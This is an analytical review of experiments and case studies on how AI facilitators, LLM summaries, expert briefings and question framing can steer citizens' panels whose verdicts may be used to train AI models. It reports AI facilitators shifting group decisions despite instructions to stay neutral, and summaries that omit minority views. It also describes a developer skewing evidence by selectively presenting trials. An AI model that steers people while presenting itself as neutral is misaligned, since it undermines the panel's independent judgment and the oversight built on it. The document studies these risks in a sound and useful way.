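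In the first experiment, 68 groups each had one round with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, one with Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and one with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The models had only a brief instruction to help the group reach a consensus. In the second experiment, 225 groups tried two versions of Gemini and no facilitator, in random order. One version mainly summarised. The other used a list of common problems, such as uneven participation or hasty agreement, with a remedy for each.

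Neither the summariser nor the problem-solver produced significantly more agreement than having no facilitator. On a scale of 0 to 100, agreement rose by an average of 7.1 points without a facilitator, 8.5 with the summariser and 7.1 with the problem-solver. There was little room for improvement, since the median group without a facilitator already finished at 100.

But groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-solving facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summariser. Parisi and colleagues think the facilitators gave unusual proposals extra weight by repeating them. One published transcript from the first experiment shows how this could work. A group was dividing money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One member had given the orphans 20 per cent, and another, who had given them nothing, offered to change.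 Gemini restated both proposals and later asked whether everyone would be comfortable giving the orphans nothing. It also invited anyone to argue for a small symbolic share, but nobody did, and all three members settled on zero. They plainly preferred animals from the start, so the restatement may only have reinforced a choice they were going to make anyway.

An AI facilitator can also make mistakes. In another transcript, GPT-5 mini suggested three splits before anyone had proposed one. It then entered a member's figures in the wrong order and failed to act on the correction, so it proposed 21 per cent for a rainforest charity when its own averaging method should have given about 14.

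The steering result is less certain than it looks. Parisi and colleagues report p-values below 0.001, though they treat the result as exploratory. Each group seems to have considered each charity once, so about 75 groups discussed the Global Fund for Women under each condition. With so few groups, a shift of 3.8 points could reach that level of significance only if the groups' average allocations had a standard deviation of about 7 points or less. That seems too low, because groups in the transcripts gave individual charities anything from nothing to half of the money. The test probably treated individuals as independent observations, even though the three members of a group usually ended with nearly identical answers. Analysing groups instead could raise the standard error by up to 73 per cent, which would raise a p-value of 0.001 to about 0.06. The two shifts are also not fully independent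 evidence, since both are measured against the same rounds without a facilitator. If groups happened to be generous to the fund in those rounds, both facilitators would appear to have pushed money away from it.

The facilitators did not make participation more equal either. The problem-solving version identified uneven participation 277 times and chose to invite quiet members to speak in 251 of those cases, yet the variance in messages per person was 2.14, compared with 2.22 without a facilitator. People also sent slightly fewer messages when a facilitator was present. In the first experiment, Gemini, as facilitator, wrote an average of 539 words per chat, while the three humans together wrote 116. Tighter instructions in the second experiment reduced its share, but it still wrote about half of all the words as a problem-solver and nearly 60 per cent as a summariser.

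Participants often praised the facilitators for including everyone. Parisi and colleagues write that people reported greater trust in the process under the conditions that steered them, but their published questionnaire has no question about trust. Average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 with either facilitator and with none, and people felt marginally less heard when there was a facilitator. The claim about trust therefore seems to be based on which round people said they preferred. Parisi and colleagues found a significant preference for facilitation, but two of the three options included a facilitator, so people choosing at random would have preferred facilitation two-thirds of the time. Their tally of comments includes 239 that favoured having no facilitator because the group already agreed. If each came from a different person, at least 35 per cent of participants preferred no facilitator.

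These experiments used five-minute chats between strangers who had little to disagree about and a reason to agree quickly. A panel that meets for four days might correct a facilitator's slips, or might hear the same slanted summary repeatedly. The experiments also had no human facilitators, so they can't show whether a chatbot steers more than a person would. The Yale moderators moved votes by up to 20 points, but they argued openly for one side and nobody instructed them to be neutral. Any steering by Gemini in the second experiment happened despite explicit instructions not to suggest allocations or take sides.

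Another Finnish experiment may separate some of these effects. In spring 2026 researchers at the University of Turku held discussions among students about the use of AI in higher education. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a design with four combinations, varying whether groups used AI to learn about the topic and whether they used it to bring different viewpoints together. According to the project's final report, *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies*, 470 students took part in 86 small groups, each with a trained facilitator, and wrote 258 recommendations. Jäske and colleagues plan to compare knowledge, attitudes and trust across the four combinations, but their abstract gives no results.

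### What a summary leaves out

A panel of 100 people at ten tables produces far more discussion than anyone can read before the final session, so someone has to condense it. A language model can do this in minutes. The verdict then depends on the summary, even if the discussion was flawless, because members may vote on proposals that they recognise but that leave out something many of them said.

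In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), Zhu, Yang and colleagues tested 18 language models on this task. They collected 300 written opinions on each of ten questions, from tipping to refugee policy, and had the models summarise them. Other people each wrote an opinion and rated how well a summary reflected it. Zhu and colleagues trained a smaller model to predict these ratings, which let them score every summary against every opinion.

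All 18 models represented minority opinions less well. The average gap was 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.3 points on the five-point scale people had used. This was about 34 times the gap between randomly chosen sets of opinions. In a separate test with 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, people said whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. The gap was 0.08 on tariffs, or about 0.6 points out of five, but only about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives.

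A fair summary could also show a gap of this kind, because any short account of 300 opinions will resemble a typical one more than an unusual one. Zhu and colleagues had no human-written summaries for comparison. In the test across all ten questions, they identified minority opinions by how much the text differed from the rest, which can also pick out comments that are merely odd or off topic. Their scoring model had a correlation of only about 0.48 with human ratings, although the general-purpose models they tried as judges did much worse. The participants also wrote their opinions alone, without any discussion.

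The order of the comments may matter less than Zhu and colleagues suggest in their abstract, where they warn that models are sensitive to it. In an appendix, they report testing two models on lists of 500 and 1,000 comments and finding no consistent difference between how earlier and later comments fared. A more direct test would be to shuffle the same comments and see whether the summary changes.

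Summaries that each seem fair to their own table can together misrepresent the panel. Suppose that one person at each of the ten tables thinks the assistant should ask whether the user is stopping the medicine because of its cost. These people make up a tenth of the panel, but each is the only one at their table with that view. If ten human note-takers each had an independent 30 per cent chance of recording the point, at least one report would include it 97 per cent of the time. If one program wrote all ten reports and always left out points raised by only one person at a table, none of the reports would include it.

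A final vote offers only partial protection. The 38 members who wanted the assistant to withhold help can still vote against the majority's text. But members can't vote for a proposal about cost that never reached the ballot, and people reading a fluent draft late on the last day may not notice that the proposal is missing.

### One facilitator at every table

The main attraction of AI-run discussion is scale. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI can extend deliberation from a few hundred people to many thousands, because each additional participant needs computing power but no extra staff. They estimate that the cost of running models at a given quality has fallen roughly tenfold a year. They also list the loss of minority views as a danger. Pei and Pentland also co-authored the study of summaries.

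A program also treats tables more consistently than human facilitators do, but this is an advantage only if the program's own lean is small. Suppose that human facilitators' effects on a vote have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and no common direction. If *F* facilitators share the tables equally, they typically add an error of 10/√*F* points to the panel's result. One facilitator adds 10 points, four add 5 and twelve add 2.9. A program with a lean of 4 points adds 4 points however many tables it runs, which is less than one human facilitator typically adds but more than twelve do.

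Human facilitators who took the same training course may also share a lean. If that lean is *h* points, the typical error from *F* facilitators becomes √(*h*² + 100/*F*). With a shared lean of 3 points, twelve facilitators would add about 4.2 points of error, very slightly more than the program would. An organiser therefore needs to know both the program's lean and the humans' shared lean before choosing between them.

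A larger event with more human facilitators would reduce the random part of their error, but it would not reduce the bias of a program used in every group. That shared bias therefore matters most in very large events, where AI facilitation is most attractive.

The best argument for an AI facilitator is that people can inspect it. Parisi and colleagues published their prompts in full, including one with the kind of problem an auditor might look for. It describes the summarising facilitator as neutral, but one of the sample replies reads "it seems like everyone wants to help people over planet". An organiser whose charities included both humanitarian and environmental causes could delete that line before the event, whereas nobody can list a human facilitator's habits or edit them so precisely.

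An organiser can also test a summariser by rerunning it on the same transcript with one instruction changed, or by inserting a rare opinion and checking whether the summary includes it. The conversation is harder to repeat because the participants remember it. At their usual settings, models produce different output from run to run. Developers also withdraw old versions, so an organiser would need to keep a fixed version to repeat a test later.

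The apparent shift of 5.5 points for the Global Fund for Women was visible in the charity experiment only because some rounds had no facilitator. Comparing only the two versions of Gemini would have shown a gap of 1.7 points. A panel needs a similar comparison, with some tables that have no program or that trained humans run.

Using several models across tables might turn part of the shared lean into differences between tables, which would average out. The models in the first charity experiment did behave differently, with Claude intervening twice in an average chat and Gemini six times. But this works only for leans that the models don't share. The minority gap that Zhu and colleagues measured was between 0.031 and 0.040 for all 18 models, which came from six companies, so switching between those models would barely reduce it.

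### When a model helps to train its successor

Suppose the developer in the running example uses its own chatbot to facilitate the panel on prescribed medicines, trains the next version on the panel's verdict, and then uses that version to facilitate the next panel. Each step is already feasible. The Google DeepMind researchers used Google's own model as a facilitator, and Sana and colleagues trained small models on the choices of a sortition panel.

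Whether such a loop amplifies a lean depends on what kind of influence the model has. Let *m* be the support that the explain-then-help answer would get without the model's influence, and let *x* be the share of test cases in which the current model gives that answer itself. Suppose the model pulls the panel a fraction *λ* of the way towards its own behaviour, and that training then makes the next model match the verdict exactly. The next model's share is

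*x*′ = *m* + *λ*(*x* − *m*)

If *m* is 60 per cent, *x* is 80 per cent and *λ* is 0.2, the panel gives the answer 64 per cent support. The next model starts from 64 per cent, and its panel arrives at 60.8 per cent. The original lean nearly disappears after two rounds, so the loop corrects itself as long as people mostly resist the model.

A constant push from the model causes a lasting error. The model might add 4 points to the same answer every time, regardless of how it answers users, for example by leaving a certain objection out of its summaries. The next model's share is then *m* + *λ*(*x* − *m*) + 4, which settles at *m* + 4/(1 − *λ*) over repeated rounds. The lasting error is 5 points when *λ* is 0.2 and 10 points when *λ* is 0.6, because a higher *λ* carries more of each model's error over to the next.

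For the silent human facilitators in Tanzania, the equivalent of *λ* was close to zero. Parisi and colleagues did not test whether groups moved towards the model's own preferences, so their results don't give a value of *λ* for chatbots. A developer could estimate it by randomly assigning tables to models that behave differently on the question. The calculation also assumes that *m* stays fixed. If panel members have spent years asking earlier versions of the model for advice, they may already share some of its habits, and even tables without a facilitator would no longer be an independent check.

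The developer also has an interest in some of the answers. For example, a panel might consider whether the chatbot should send people to a doctor more often, a change that could make it safer but less popular. Enríquez and colleagues want language models kept at a distance from formal decisions. A panel whose verdict only informs public debate would meet that condition, but it is much less clear that a panel whose verdict becomes a training target would.

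Asking participants whether they liked the facilitator will not expose the problem and could make it worse. In the charity experiment, people were equally satisfied with and without a facilitator, so their ratings would not have revealed that the allocation of money had shifted. Developers often train and select models on people's preferences, and Parisi and colleagues argue that this rewards facilitators that feel effective even when they do not improve the group's decisions. If a developer used panel members' ratings to improve its facilitator, later versions might become more pleasant to work with while steering the group just as much.

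## How do briefings and expert witnesses shape the verdict?

Facilitators, human or automated, work with evidence that someone else has chosen. That evidence can sway a panel through the facts it includes, the options it makes look feasible, the authority of the people who present it, and its order and format. Experimenters have mostly tested order and format, and have found little effect. Content probably matters more, but researchers have hardly ever varied it, and most findings about options and authority come from observing single assemblies.

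### Removing or reordering the experts

*We dropped the expert Q&A from half our workshops. It barely mattered* describes a 2026 experiment by Nesta, a British innovation foundation. Nesta ran 36 workshops on AI in public services for 280 people who broadly reflected the UK population. It randomly assigned them to workshops, half of which included a question session with an independent AI expert. Attitudes moved by 0.39 points on a five-point scale with or without that session. The figure is an average across five statements about topics including trust in public-sector AI, comfort with it and knowledge of it.

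As Nesta acknowledges, the experiment could have missed a small effect. If individual shifts had a standard deviation of 0.6 points and a correlation of 0.05 within workshops, the margin of error would be about 0.16 points either way, or two-fifths of the whole shift.

The experiment did not test the effect of briefings, so it does not show that they are harmless. Every participant watched the same nine animated videos, which the team made with experts and independent reviewers checked for balance. Because everyone saw the same videos, comparing the workshops could not reveal any bias in the videos. The videos may also explain why the expert made no difference. The team had researched what participants were likely to ask and answered many of those questions in the videos, so the expert may have had little to add.

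*Expert hearings in mini-publics* (Leino, Kulha and colleagues, 2022) reports on a Finnish experiment that varied the order in which panel members heard from experts. The 70-member online panel discussed COVID-19 restrictions over a weekend in March 2021. Half the members questioned two health experts on Saturday and a law professor and a sociologist on Sunday, and the other half questioned the same experts in reverse order. The health experts worried more about people ignoring the rules, while the law professor and sociologist stressed basic rights and the harm that strict measures caused.

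Among members who heard the health experts first, support for binding orders over recommendations rose by 0.46 points on a five-point scale. It fell by 0.63 points on Sunday, after they heard the other pair of experts. By the end, neither half of the panel had moved significantly from its starting point on that question. Support for specific measures, such as closing schools and limiting public events, rose by similar amounts in both halves (2.7 and 2.4 points on a 50-point index).

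Leino and colleagues had expected the first experts to set a lasting frame, but their results count against a strong effect of that kind. The last speakers could still have had a sizeable effect. On binding orders, the half that heard the health experts on Sunday finished slightly more favourable than it began, and the other half finished slightly less favourable. Those changes differed by 0.31 points, with a margin of error of nearly 0.6 points either way.

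The format also limited the experts, because members wrote the questions in small groups and each expert had about two minutes per answer. Even so, the choice of experts influenced what members asked. They put most of their questions about the side effects of restrictions to the legal and social experts, and asked only the health experts about variants and vaccine coverage. If the organisers had invited only health experts, members might have heard much less about side effects, whatever the order of the speakers.

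### The facts a panel hears

Members' opinions seem to change more during the evidence stage than during the formal discussion that follows. In 2013 and 2014 researchers held three citizens' juries in Scottish towns on how to decide where wind farms should go. *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) analyses questionnaires that the 47 jurors filled in at four points. The table gives the jurors' average support for wind power, on a scale from −12 to 12.

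| Town | Start | After the witnesses | After a break of two or three weeks | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream (no wind farm) | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Helensburgh (wind farm proposed) | 0.4 | −6.6 | −6.4 | −8.2 |
| Aberfeldy (wind farm operating) | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

Each jury heard an academic overview, two witnesses in favour of wind power and two against. Average support fell in every town after the witnesses had spoken, though the drop in Aberfeldy was too small to rule out chance. Having the same number of witnesses on each side does not guarantee that the two sides will be equally persuasive. The jurors may already have known the case for wind power better than the case against it, so the fall in support does not show that the evidence was slanted.

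The drop in Helensburgh was nearly seven times the drop in Aberfeldy, although both juries followed the same programme. If that difference came from the towns themselves, a briefing has no single effect that an organiser can measure once and subtract. For example, a briefing on medicines might hardly move a panel of healthy thirty-year-olds but move older people who take several drugs a day. But each town had only one jury, so the difference could also reflect a persuasive juror or an unusual mix of people. In Coldstream, two of the five witnesses also had to be replaced.

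Facts alone do not explain the shift during the evidence stage. Jurors also discussed which questions to ask, cross-examined the witnesses and talked informally. Curato and colleagues note that members of minipublics often say they learn a lot from people unlike themselves. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2011 Irish experiment in which a control group that received the same information packs as the panel, but did not deliberate, changed its opinions less than the panel did. In Tanzania, too, people who only watched a film about gas policy hardly changed their views. Evidence may have more effect on people who expect to discuss it and defend a position in front of others.

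None of these studies shows how much a panel's verdict would change if its briefing contained different facts. To find out, an organiser could write two accurate briefings of the same length, one leading with relapse rates among people who stop a medicine and the other with the side effects they avoid, and give each to half the tables.

The closest experiments tested other questions. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* describes a randomised trial that separated the components of a deliberative poll on airport expansion and the sharing of local revenue. All participants received balanced briefing materials beforehand. In *Framing Public Discussion of Gay Civil Unions*, Price, Nir and Cappella (2005) randomly gave 50 online groups one of two framings of the same issue, which is closer to a test of question wording. A field experiment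 in a New Jersey school district did vary the information people received before they ranked ways to close a budget gap, but it was designed to test whether groups undervalue facts that few members know at the start, an effect psychologists have found in other settings.

If panels also give extra weight to facts that every member already shares, whoever writes the common briefing has an advantage over the only member who knows what it is like to stop an antidepressant.

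Arguments about biased briefings are hard to settle without a direct test. Before national forums on the US budget in 2010, one commentator predicted that the briefing materials would "virtually guarantee" support for large cuts to Social Security and Medicare, the public pension and health programmes.

### The options that experts put forward

Experts can also shape a verdict by deciding which answers members consider. The Irish Citizens' Assembly spent two weekends on climate change in 2017, and researchers later compared it with a Dutch online exercise, using documents, videos, surveys and interviews. In Ireland, 15 witnesses proposed about 60 policy options. Members could add their own, but all 13 final recommendations reflected experts' proposals, and each won at least 80 per cent of the vote.

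An advisory group of six experts helped choose the witnesses and was then supposed to give technical help with the ballot. One of its members told the researchers that the group had raised "the bulk of the recommendations". An assembly member recalled asking the experts to "tell us what to advise, we don't know enough on this".

The Dutch exercise restricted the options before anyone took part. About 10,800 people used an online tool to choose among ten measures for cutting emissions by 55 per cent, within a fixed budget. Some participants used a text box to suggest other measures, including legal rights for nature, but the researchers put only a sample of these ideas in their report and left them out of its main conclusions. They also analysed 2,000 comments on the exercise, and the most common complaint, made in 148 of them, was that the set of options was too limited.

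The resemblance between the Irish recommendations and the experts' proposals is weaker evidence of control than it appears. A good list of 60 climate measures covers most of what a sensible person might suggest, so members who reasoned entirely for themselves would probably have chosen measures from it too. The researchers also found that options were more likely to reach the final list if several experts presented them or one argued for them strongly. This is stronger evidence, although experts may repeat an option because it is good.

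The experts also did not make the panel timid. It recommended taxing greenhouse gas emissions from farming, a proposal the prime minister rejected as soon as the report came out. The comparison with the Netherlands can't isolate the experts' role, because the two exercises differed in country, length and format, and two of the researchers had helped build the Dutch tool.

Experts can inform members without giving them a list of measures to choose from. At Austria's climate assembly, experts described general areas where policy could make a difference, and members came up with the measures themselves. This gives members more freedom but also more chances to recommend something that won't work.

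### Whether members defer to authority

If panel members simply deferred to experts, it would be cheaper to ask the experts directly. One team looked for signs of such deference in more than 380,000 words from the public sessions of the Irish assembly, which also covered abortion, ageing and referendums. Using software that groups words into topics when they tend to occur together, the team compared 64 expert presentations with the question sessions that followed. When an expert spoke almost entirely about one topic, the model predicted that this topic would fill about half of a later session. Opening addresses and procedural items had no such effect. The team concluded that experts structured the discussion without dominating it.

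However, the transcripts of the question sessions include the experts' answers, so part of the overlap comes from experts still talking about their own subjects. The measure also captures what people talked about, not what they believed, and a member who thinks a witness is wrong may ask only about that witness's testimony. Nobody recorded the private table discussions, where deference would have mattered most.

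Presentations by the 23 female experts drew a weaker response than those by the 41 men. The gap was more than half a standard deviation after the team adjusted for the issue and the experts' professional background. Members may have been responding to the speaker's sex as well as to the testimony, but the organisers did not assign speakers to subjects at random, so the women may have covered matters that prompted fewer questions. A stronger test would have a man and a woman give the same testimony to different tables.

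Panel members responded less to academics than to other witnesses in one analysis and about equally in another. They also paid as much attention to people with first-hand experience as to academics. These findings do not fit the idea that members simply defer to credentials.

The gap between men and women matters most to a convener when male and female witnesses take opposite sides. Suppose a panel hears three women argue that the chatbot should withhold help and three men argue that it should not. The witnesses are balanced by sex and by position, but one side may still get a weaker hearing. Mixing men and women on each side would remove that problem, even if nobody knows how large it is.

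Outsiders can rarely check such details. *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (Roberts, Salamon and colleagues, 2022) reviewed public reports on 23 British minipublics about climate change. All the reports gave some demographic information about the members, but none gave any about the witnesses, included targets for their diversity or explained in detail how organisers had picked them. Some organisers may have taken more care than their reports show.

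### Who chooses the witnesses

*Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020) ranks five ways of choosing witnesses. Selection by the convener ranks lowest, followed by selection by an oversight board. Letting members set the criteria or choose from a list of willing candidates ranks higher, and letting them name the witnesses themselves ranks highest. The ranking is based on an argument about who should hold power, not on a comparison of verdicts.

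Roberts and colleagues themselves raise a practical objection to the top-ranked option. Members may not know enough at the start to say whom they need to hear, and they may choose people who agree with them. A separate study of a minipublic gives some support to the second worry. Its members showed confirmation bias when they chose between news articles, and the researchers found no evidence that taking part had reduced it. A list of candidates from several sides might limit both problems, though whoever writes the list regains some of the influence.

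Oversight boards also differ in their membership. Ireland's advisory group consisted of specialists in climate change and deliberation. The board that chose witnesses for the Scottish juries included advocates and opponents of wind farms, so each side could object to a biased selection, though neither would necessarily notice an omission that suited them both.

The 2025 Dutch citizens' assembly on climate let members choose their information and experts as far as possible. In *The Experts the People Want*, Jacobs, Sipma and Praprotnik designed a survey experiment around it. Half the respondents read that members had chosen the experts, and half read only that experts had informed the members. This tests whether outsiders trust the information more when members choose the experts, not whether members reach a better verdict.

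Public trust may be a poor guide to good design. Mar and Gastil (2021) ran survey experiments about minipublics in three American states and found that describing specific design features did not make the panels seem more legitimate. One result suggested that people trusted a panel less when they knew it had heard balanced testimony from partisans. A convener who cared mainly about appearances might therefore drop the opposing witnesses, even though they are the most likely to point out what the other side omitted.

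In *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?*, Newig reviews 92 empirical studies and finds substantial evidence that experts influence recommendations. He argues that whether this influence is undue depends on the design of the process and its political context. Experts have more influence when time is short, the subject is highly technical, or organisers choose experts from a narrow range or without explaining how. Members show more independence when they have longer to deliberate, hear competing experts and work with neutral facilitators. Assemblies that have more time probably differ in other ways too, so these patterns do not show how much any one safeguard would help.

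### Who can brief a panel about a developer's own model?

A panel on AI behaviour could easily meet all of Newig's conditions for strong expert influence. The subject is technical, the panel has only a few days, and the developer may choose the witnesses. The developer also holds most of the evidence, including users' conversations, internal test results and experience of what training can achieve. None of the studies above involved a company that briefed a panel about its own product and then trained the product on the verdict, so the arguments here rest on analogy and on the company's incentives.

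Excluding the developer would leave the panel badly informed. Its staff may be the only people who know how often users say they are about to stop taking a medicine, what those users do after different replies, and whether a new rule would make the model refuse to answer harmless questions. If members wanted the assistant to withhold help until the user had spoken to a doctor, an engineer could point out that the model cannot check this, so anyone could get around the rule by lying. Members might still keep the rule, but they should know about this weakness before they decide.

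Having the company in the room also has some advantages. Members can question a witness whose interest is obvious, whereas a company that supplies only background documents may influence them without facing any questions. Nesta suggests that experts who hear the public's reasoning may feel more responsible for acting on it, but has not yet tested this. That would matter most for the engineers who will turn the verdict into training data.

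One reason to use independent witnesses is that the developer has a stake in the answer. Members can't easily correct for this because they may not know which way the company is biased. It has a reason to favour quick help, since users may abandon a chatbot that lectures them, but fear of lawsuits also gives it a reason to send everyone to a doctor.

A more serious problem is that a developer can mislead a panel without saying anything false. Suppose it has run 20 trials comparing two replies, one that explains the risks and then helps, and one that withholds help. Each trial measures the share of users who later contact their prescriber. The replies actually do equally well, but each trial's estimate of the difference has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the developer presents the five trials most favourable to helping, they will show an average advantage of about 3.6 points.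 All five results are genuine, so a reviewer who checks them for accuracy will find nothing wrong. Only someone with the results of all 20 trials can detect the selection.

An independent witness who relies on what the company has published will therefore pass on the same skew with more credibility. To correct this, independent experts need access to the full set of results and, ideally, to the model itself, so that they can run tests the company did not think of or preferred not to run. If the company can withdraw that access, experts who depend on it for future research have a reason to soften their criticism.

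Experts who are independent of the developer don't share its particular interest, but they may have causes of their own. A psychiatrist may overestimate the danger of stopping a drug because she mostly sees patients for whom it went badly, and a campaigner for patients' autonomy may underestimate it. The Irish advisory group had no product to sell, yet by one member's account it supplied most of the recommendations.

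Claims about feasibility need the most care, because they can remove an option before members have discussed it. If an engineer tells the panel that the model can't reliably distinguish dangerous medicines from harmless ones, the reason could be that several attempts failed, that a solution would cost more than the company wants to spend, or that nobody has tried. Only the first is a technical limit, and the second is a judgement about priorities that the panel may be there to make. An independent engineer with access to the model could help members find out which reason applies.

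A panel could use both kinds of witness, as the wind farm juries did. Trade bodies, universities and campaign groups all took part. One academic presented an overview, and the other witnesses argued openly for or against. Oregon's panels on ballot measures similarly hear supporters, opponents and neutral experts. An AI developer could likewise testify as an interested party, answering questions and defending its preferred rule, while independent people write the common briefing and choose the other witnesses.

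This arrangement depends on the developer being willing to share its evidence. It may have legitimate reasons to refuse, since users' conversations about their medicines are private and some test results could help people misuse the model. Independent experts could read such material in confidence and tell the panel whether the public summary is fair. If the developer refuses even that, members should know before they vote, and they could reasonably give its favourable results less weight.

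## How far does the way a question is put decide the answer?

The convener's wording of a panel's question can limit what members discuss, which answers they can choose and what their votes mean. Discussion can weaken these effects, but mainly when members start with different framings of the issue. If the whole panel shares one framing, members may never notice it.

Framing involves at least four choices. For the panel on prescribed medicines, they are:

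- breadth: whether members consider only users who plan to stop a medicine, all medical questions, or whether people should rely on a chatbot for health advice at all
- options: which replies members choose between, and how finely the list divides them
- ballot wording: whether members finally vote on "withholding help" or on "asking the user to speak to a doctor first"
- timing: when members first have to tell the group where they stand

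Organisers of real AI exercises also write opening statements or select prompts, which restricts the options in a similar way.

### One panel, three medical questions

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the developer widens the panel's subject to medical questions in general and will test the trained model on 1,000 of them. If the members went through all 1,000, they would agree that the chatbot should refuse 150 and answer 550, and would disagree or have no view about the other 300. The developer could ask the panel when the chatbot should refuse, when it should answer, or what a good answer contains.

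| Question to the panel | What it leaves out | Likely training target | Refusals per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When should the chatbot refuse a medical question? | What a refusal costs the user, and what the remaining answers should say | Refuse the listed cases and answer the rest | 150 |
| When should it answer one? | Which unlisted questions are actually dangerous, and what the answers should say | Answer the listed cases and refuse the rest | 450 |
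| What does a good answer contain? | Whether the chatbot should answer at all | Prefer answers with the listed contents | Near 0 |

Refusing and answering are opposites, so the first two questions would produce the same rule if members sorted every case. But members leave 300 cases unsorted, and the developer's staff have to decide what happens to them. A list of refusals suggests that the chatbot may answer everything else, while a list of permitted answers suggests that it should refuse everything else. The refusal rate therefore differs by 30 percentage points, although no member has changed their mind.

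The real difference could be larger, because the question may also affect which cases come to mind. People thinking about refusals may remember overdoses, while people thinking about answers may remember a child with a fever at night.

Asking what a good answer contains would also remove the dispute over users who plan to stop a medicine. The 38 members who want the assistant to withhold help could add "tell the user to see a doctor" to the list, but they could not propose withholding help. If the developer then asked members to rank sample answers, every answer would be an attempt to help. The reward model would be trained on no comparisons that included a refusal, so its score for one would be extrapolated from other features, such as tone or length.

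A broader question such as "How should the assistant respond?" would let members raise all three issues, but it may produce a recommendation like "be careful and respectful", which leaves nearly every decision to staff. Barnes (2026), in *Framing Questions for Dialogue and Deliberation*, suggests designing separate guiding questions for dialogue, deliberation and joint decision-making. Under this approach, a panel might first discuss what people want from medical advice and only later vote on rules. Whatever the earlier questions, the developer should also ask what the chatbot should do when no rule fits.

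### The options and the ballot

How organisers divide the options can change which one wins, even if no one changes their opinion. Suppose they split the explain-then-help answer into two versions. Of its 62 supporters, 33 want the assistant to suggest a call to the prescriber and 29 want it to explain the risks without suggesting a call. If the option with the most votes wins, the 38 members who want the assistant to withhold help now win, even though the other 62 prefer either version of helping to withholding help. Asking members to rank the options or compare them in pairs would reveal this majority.

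Real briefings can divide options just as arbitrarily. Barisione (2012), in *Framing a Deliberation. Deliberative Democracy and the Challenge of Framing Processes*, examined the briefing for Tomorrow's Europe, a 2007 deliberative poll of 367 people from 27 countries. The briefing presented four approaches to paying for pensions. One "demographic" approach combined higher birth rates, immigration and movement within the European Union, which the organisers could have presented separately. A deliberative poll asks about each proposal on its own, so the grouping could not split the vote as in the example, but it may have affected how much attention each idea received.

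The obvious alternative to a long list is a debate between two sides. Public Agenda, an American research organisation, set out to test whether people talk better when they see a range of approaches. *Beyond Debate* describes the expected benefit as more civil, interesting and productive conversation. Kadlec, Sprain and Carcasson (2012) similarly compared adversarial and deliberative framings in student focus groups, some made up of trained student facilitators. Better conversation is worth having, but the verdict can still depend on the list. Experts may also narrow the list, as they perhaps did at the Irish climate assembly.

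Even with the options fixed, the final wording can strongly affect the answer. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment where people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Eighteen per cent chose radiation when told how many patients survived, and 44 per cent did when the same statistics were given as deaths. Those people answered alone, and a panel that had spent days on the subject might notice that the two descriptions are equivalent. But a developer could easily write a ballot saying that a rule "keeps 95 users in 100 safe" without considering how members would vote if it said the rule "puts 5 in 100 at risk".

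### When members have to take a position

In March 2012, 122 students in Geneva discussed whether foreigners who had lived legally in the canton for at least eight years should be able to vote and stand for office. Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014), in *Small Differences that Matter*, randomly assigned them to three kinds of discussion, with four groups of nine to eleven people in each:

- Position first: the moderator asked everyone to begin by stating a position and justifying it.
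- No position: the moderator asked people only to introduce themselves at the start, without taking a stance.
- Reflection first: the moderator asked people to begin with relevant values, principles and facts, then called for positions after about 40 minutes.

The groups talked for 75 minutes and had no briefing or experts, so the experiment separates the effect of the discussion rule from that of information. The moderators, all men in their mid-to-late twenties, only managed requests to speak. Students rated their support for six voting and candidacy rights from 0 to 10 before and after the discussion. Average support was 6.3 beforehand.

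| Result | Position first | No position | Reflection first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in support | 0.0 | −1.4 | +0.1 |
| Average size of change, in either direction | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Change in knowledge score | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Contributions that raised a relevant point | 91% | 81% | 81% |
| Contributions with no real content | 7% | 16% | 15% |
| Contributions that argued for wider rights | 13% | 2% | 8% |

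Baccaro and colleagues see a possible trade-off. People who declare a position in public may hesitate to abandon it, but having to defend it leads them to give better arguments. When participants did not have to declare and defend a position, their opinions changed more but the discussion was poorer.

The evidence for a shift in opinion is reasonably good, but the evidence about learning is weak. The main analysis tests whether each kind of group changed at all, not whether one kind changed more than another. The difference in opinion change between the no-position and position-first groups is 1.4 points, with a standard error of about 0.6. With only eight groups in the comparison, that falls just short of significance at the 5 per cent level. The difference in learning is about 0.05, with a standard error also of about 0.05, so chance could easily account for it.

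Strong arguments against foreigners' rights probably did not cause the fall in support, because only about 1 per cent of contributions in the no-position groups explicitly argued against those rights. Students may have picked up on doubts that nobody stated, or heard too few reasons in favour to sustain their original support.

They also seem to have followed their groups. If *A* is the median opinion of the other members before discussion, the estimated change in a student's support in the no-position groups was

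change = −8.83 + 1.14*A*

A student whose companions began at 6 would drop by about 2 points, one whose companions began at 7.7 would not change, and one whose companions began at 9 would rise by 1.4. The estimated slopes were 0.17 in the position-first group and 0.49 in the reflection-first group, and neither differed significantly from zero.

This means the no-position rule need not push opinion in one direction. The average fall of 1.4 points corresponds to companions who began at about 6.5. If chance had produced more favourable tables, the same equation would predict no fall, or even a rise. But four groups are too few to establish the line firmly. The slope is also suspiciously steep, since it would be 1 if members completely adopted their companions' opinion.

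After the discussion, students could sign a recommendation as a whole group, in smaller groups or individually. The no-position groups handed in 10 forms, compared with 12 from the position-first groups and 17 from the reflection-first groups. The no-position groups, whose students appeared to conform most, therefore also looked the most united. A developer who read only the recommendations might take this as a sign of strong public agreement.

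Asking for a joint text does not necessarily change private opinions. Baccaro and colleagues cite an experiment on nuclear power by Setälä, Grönlund and Herne, who compared groups that voted by secret ballot with groups that wrote a common statement. Opinions did not change in systematically different ways between the two, but members who wrote a statement learned more.

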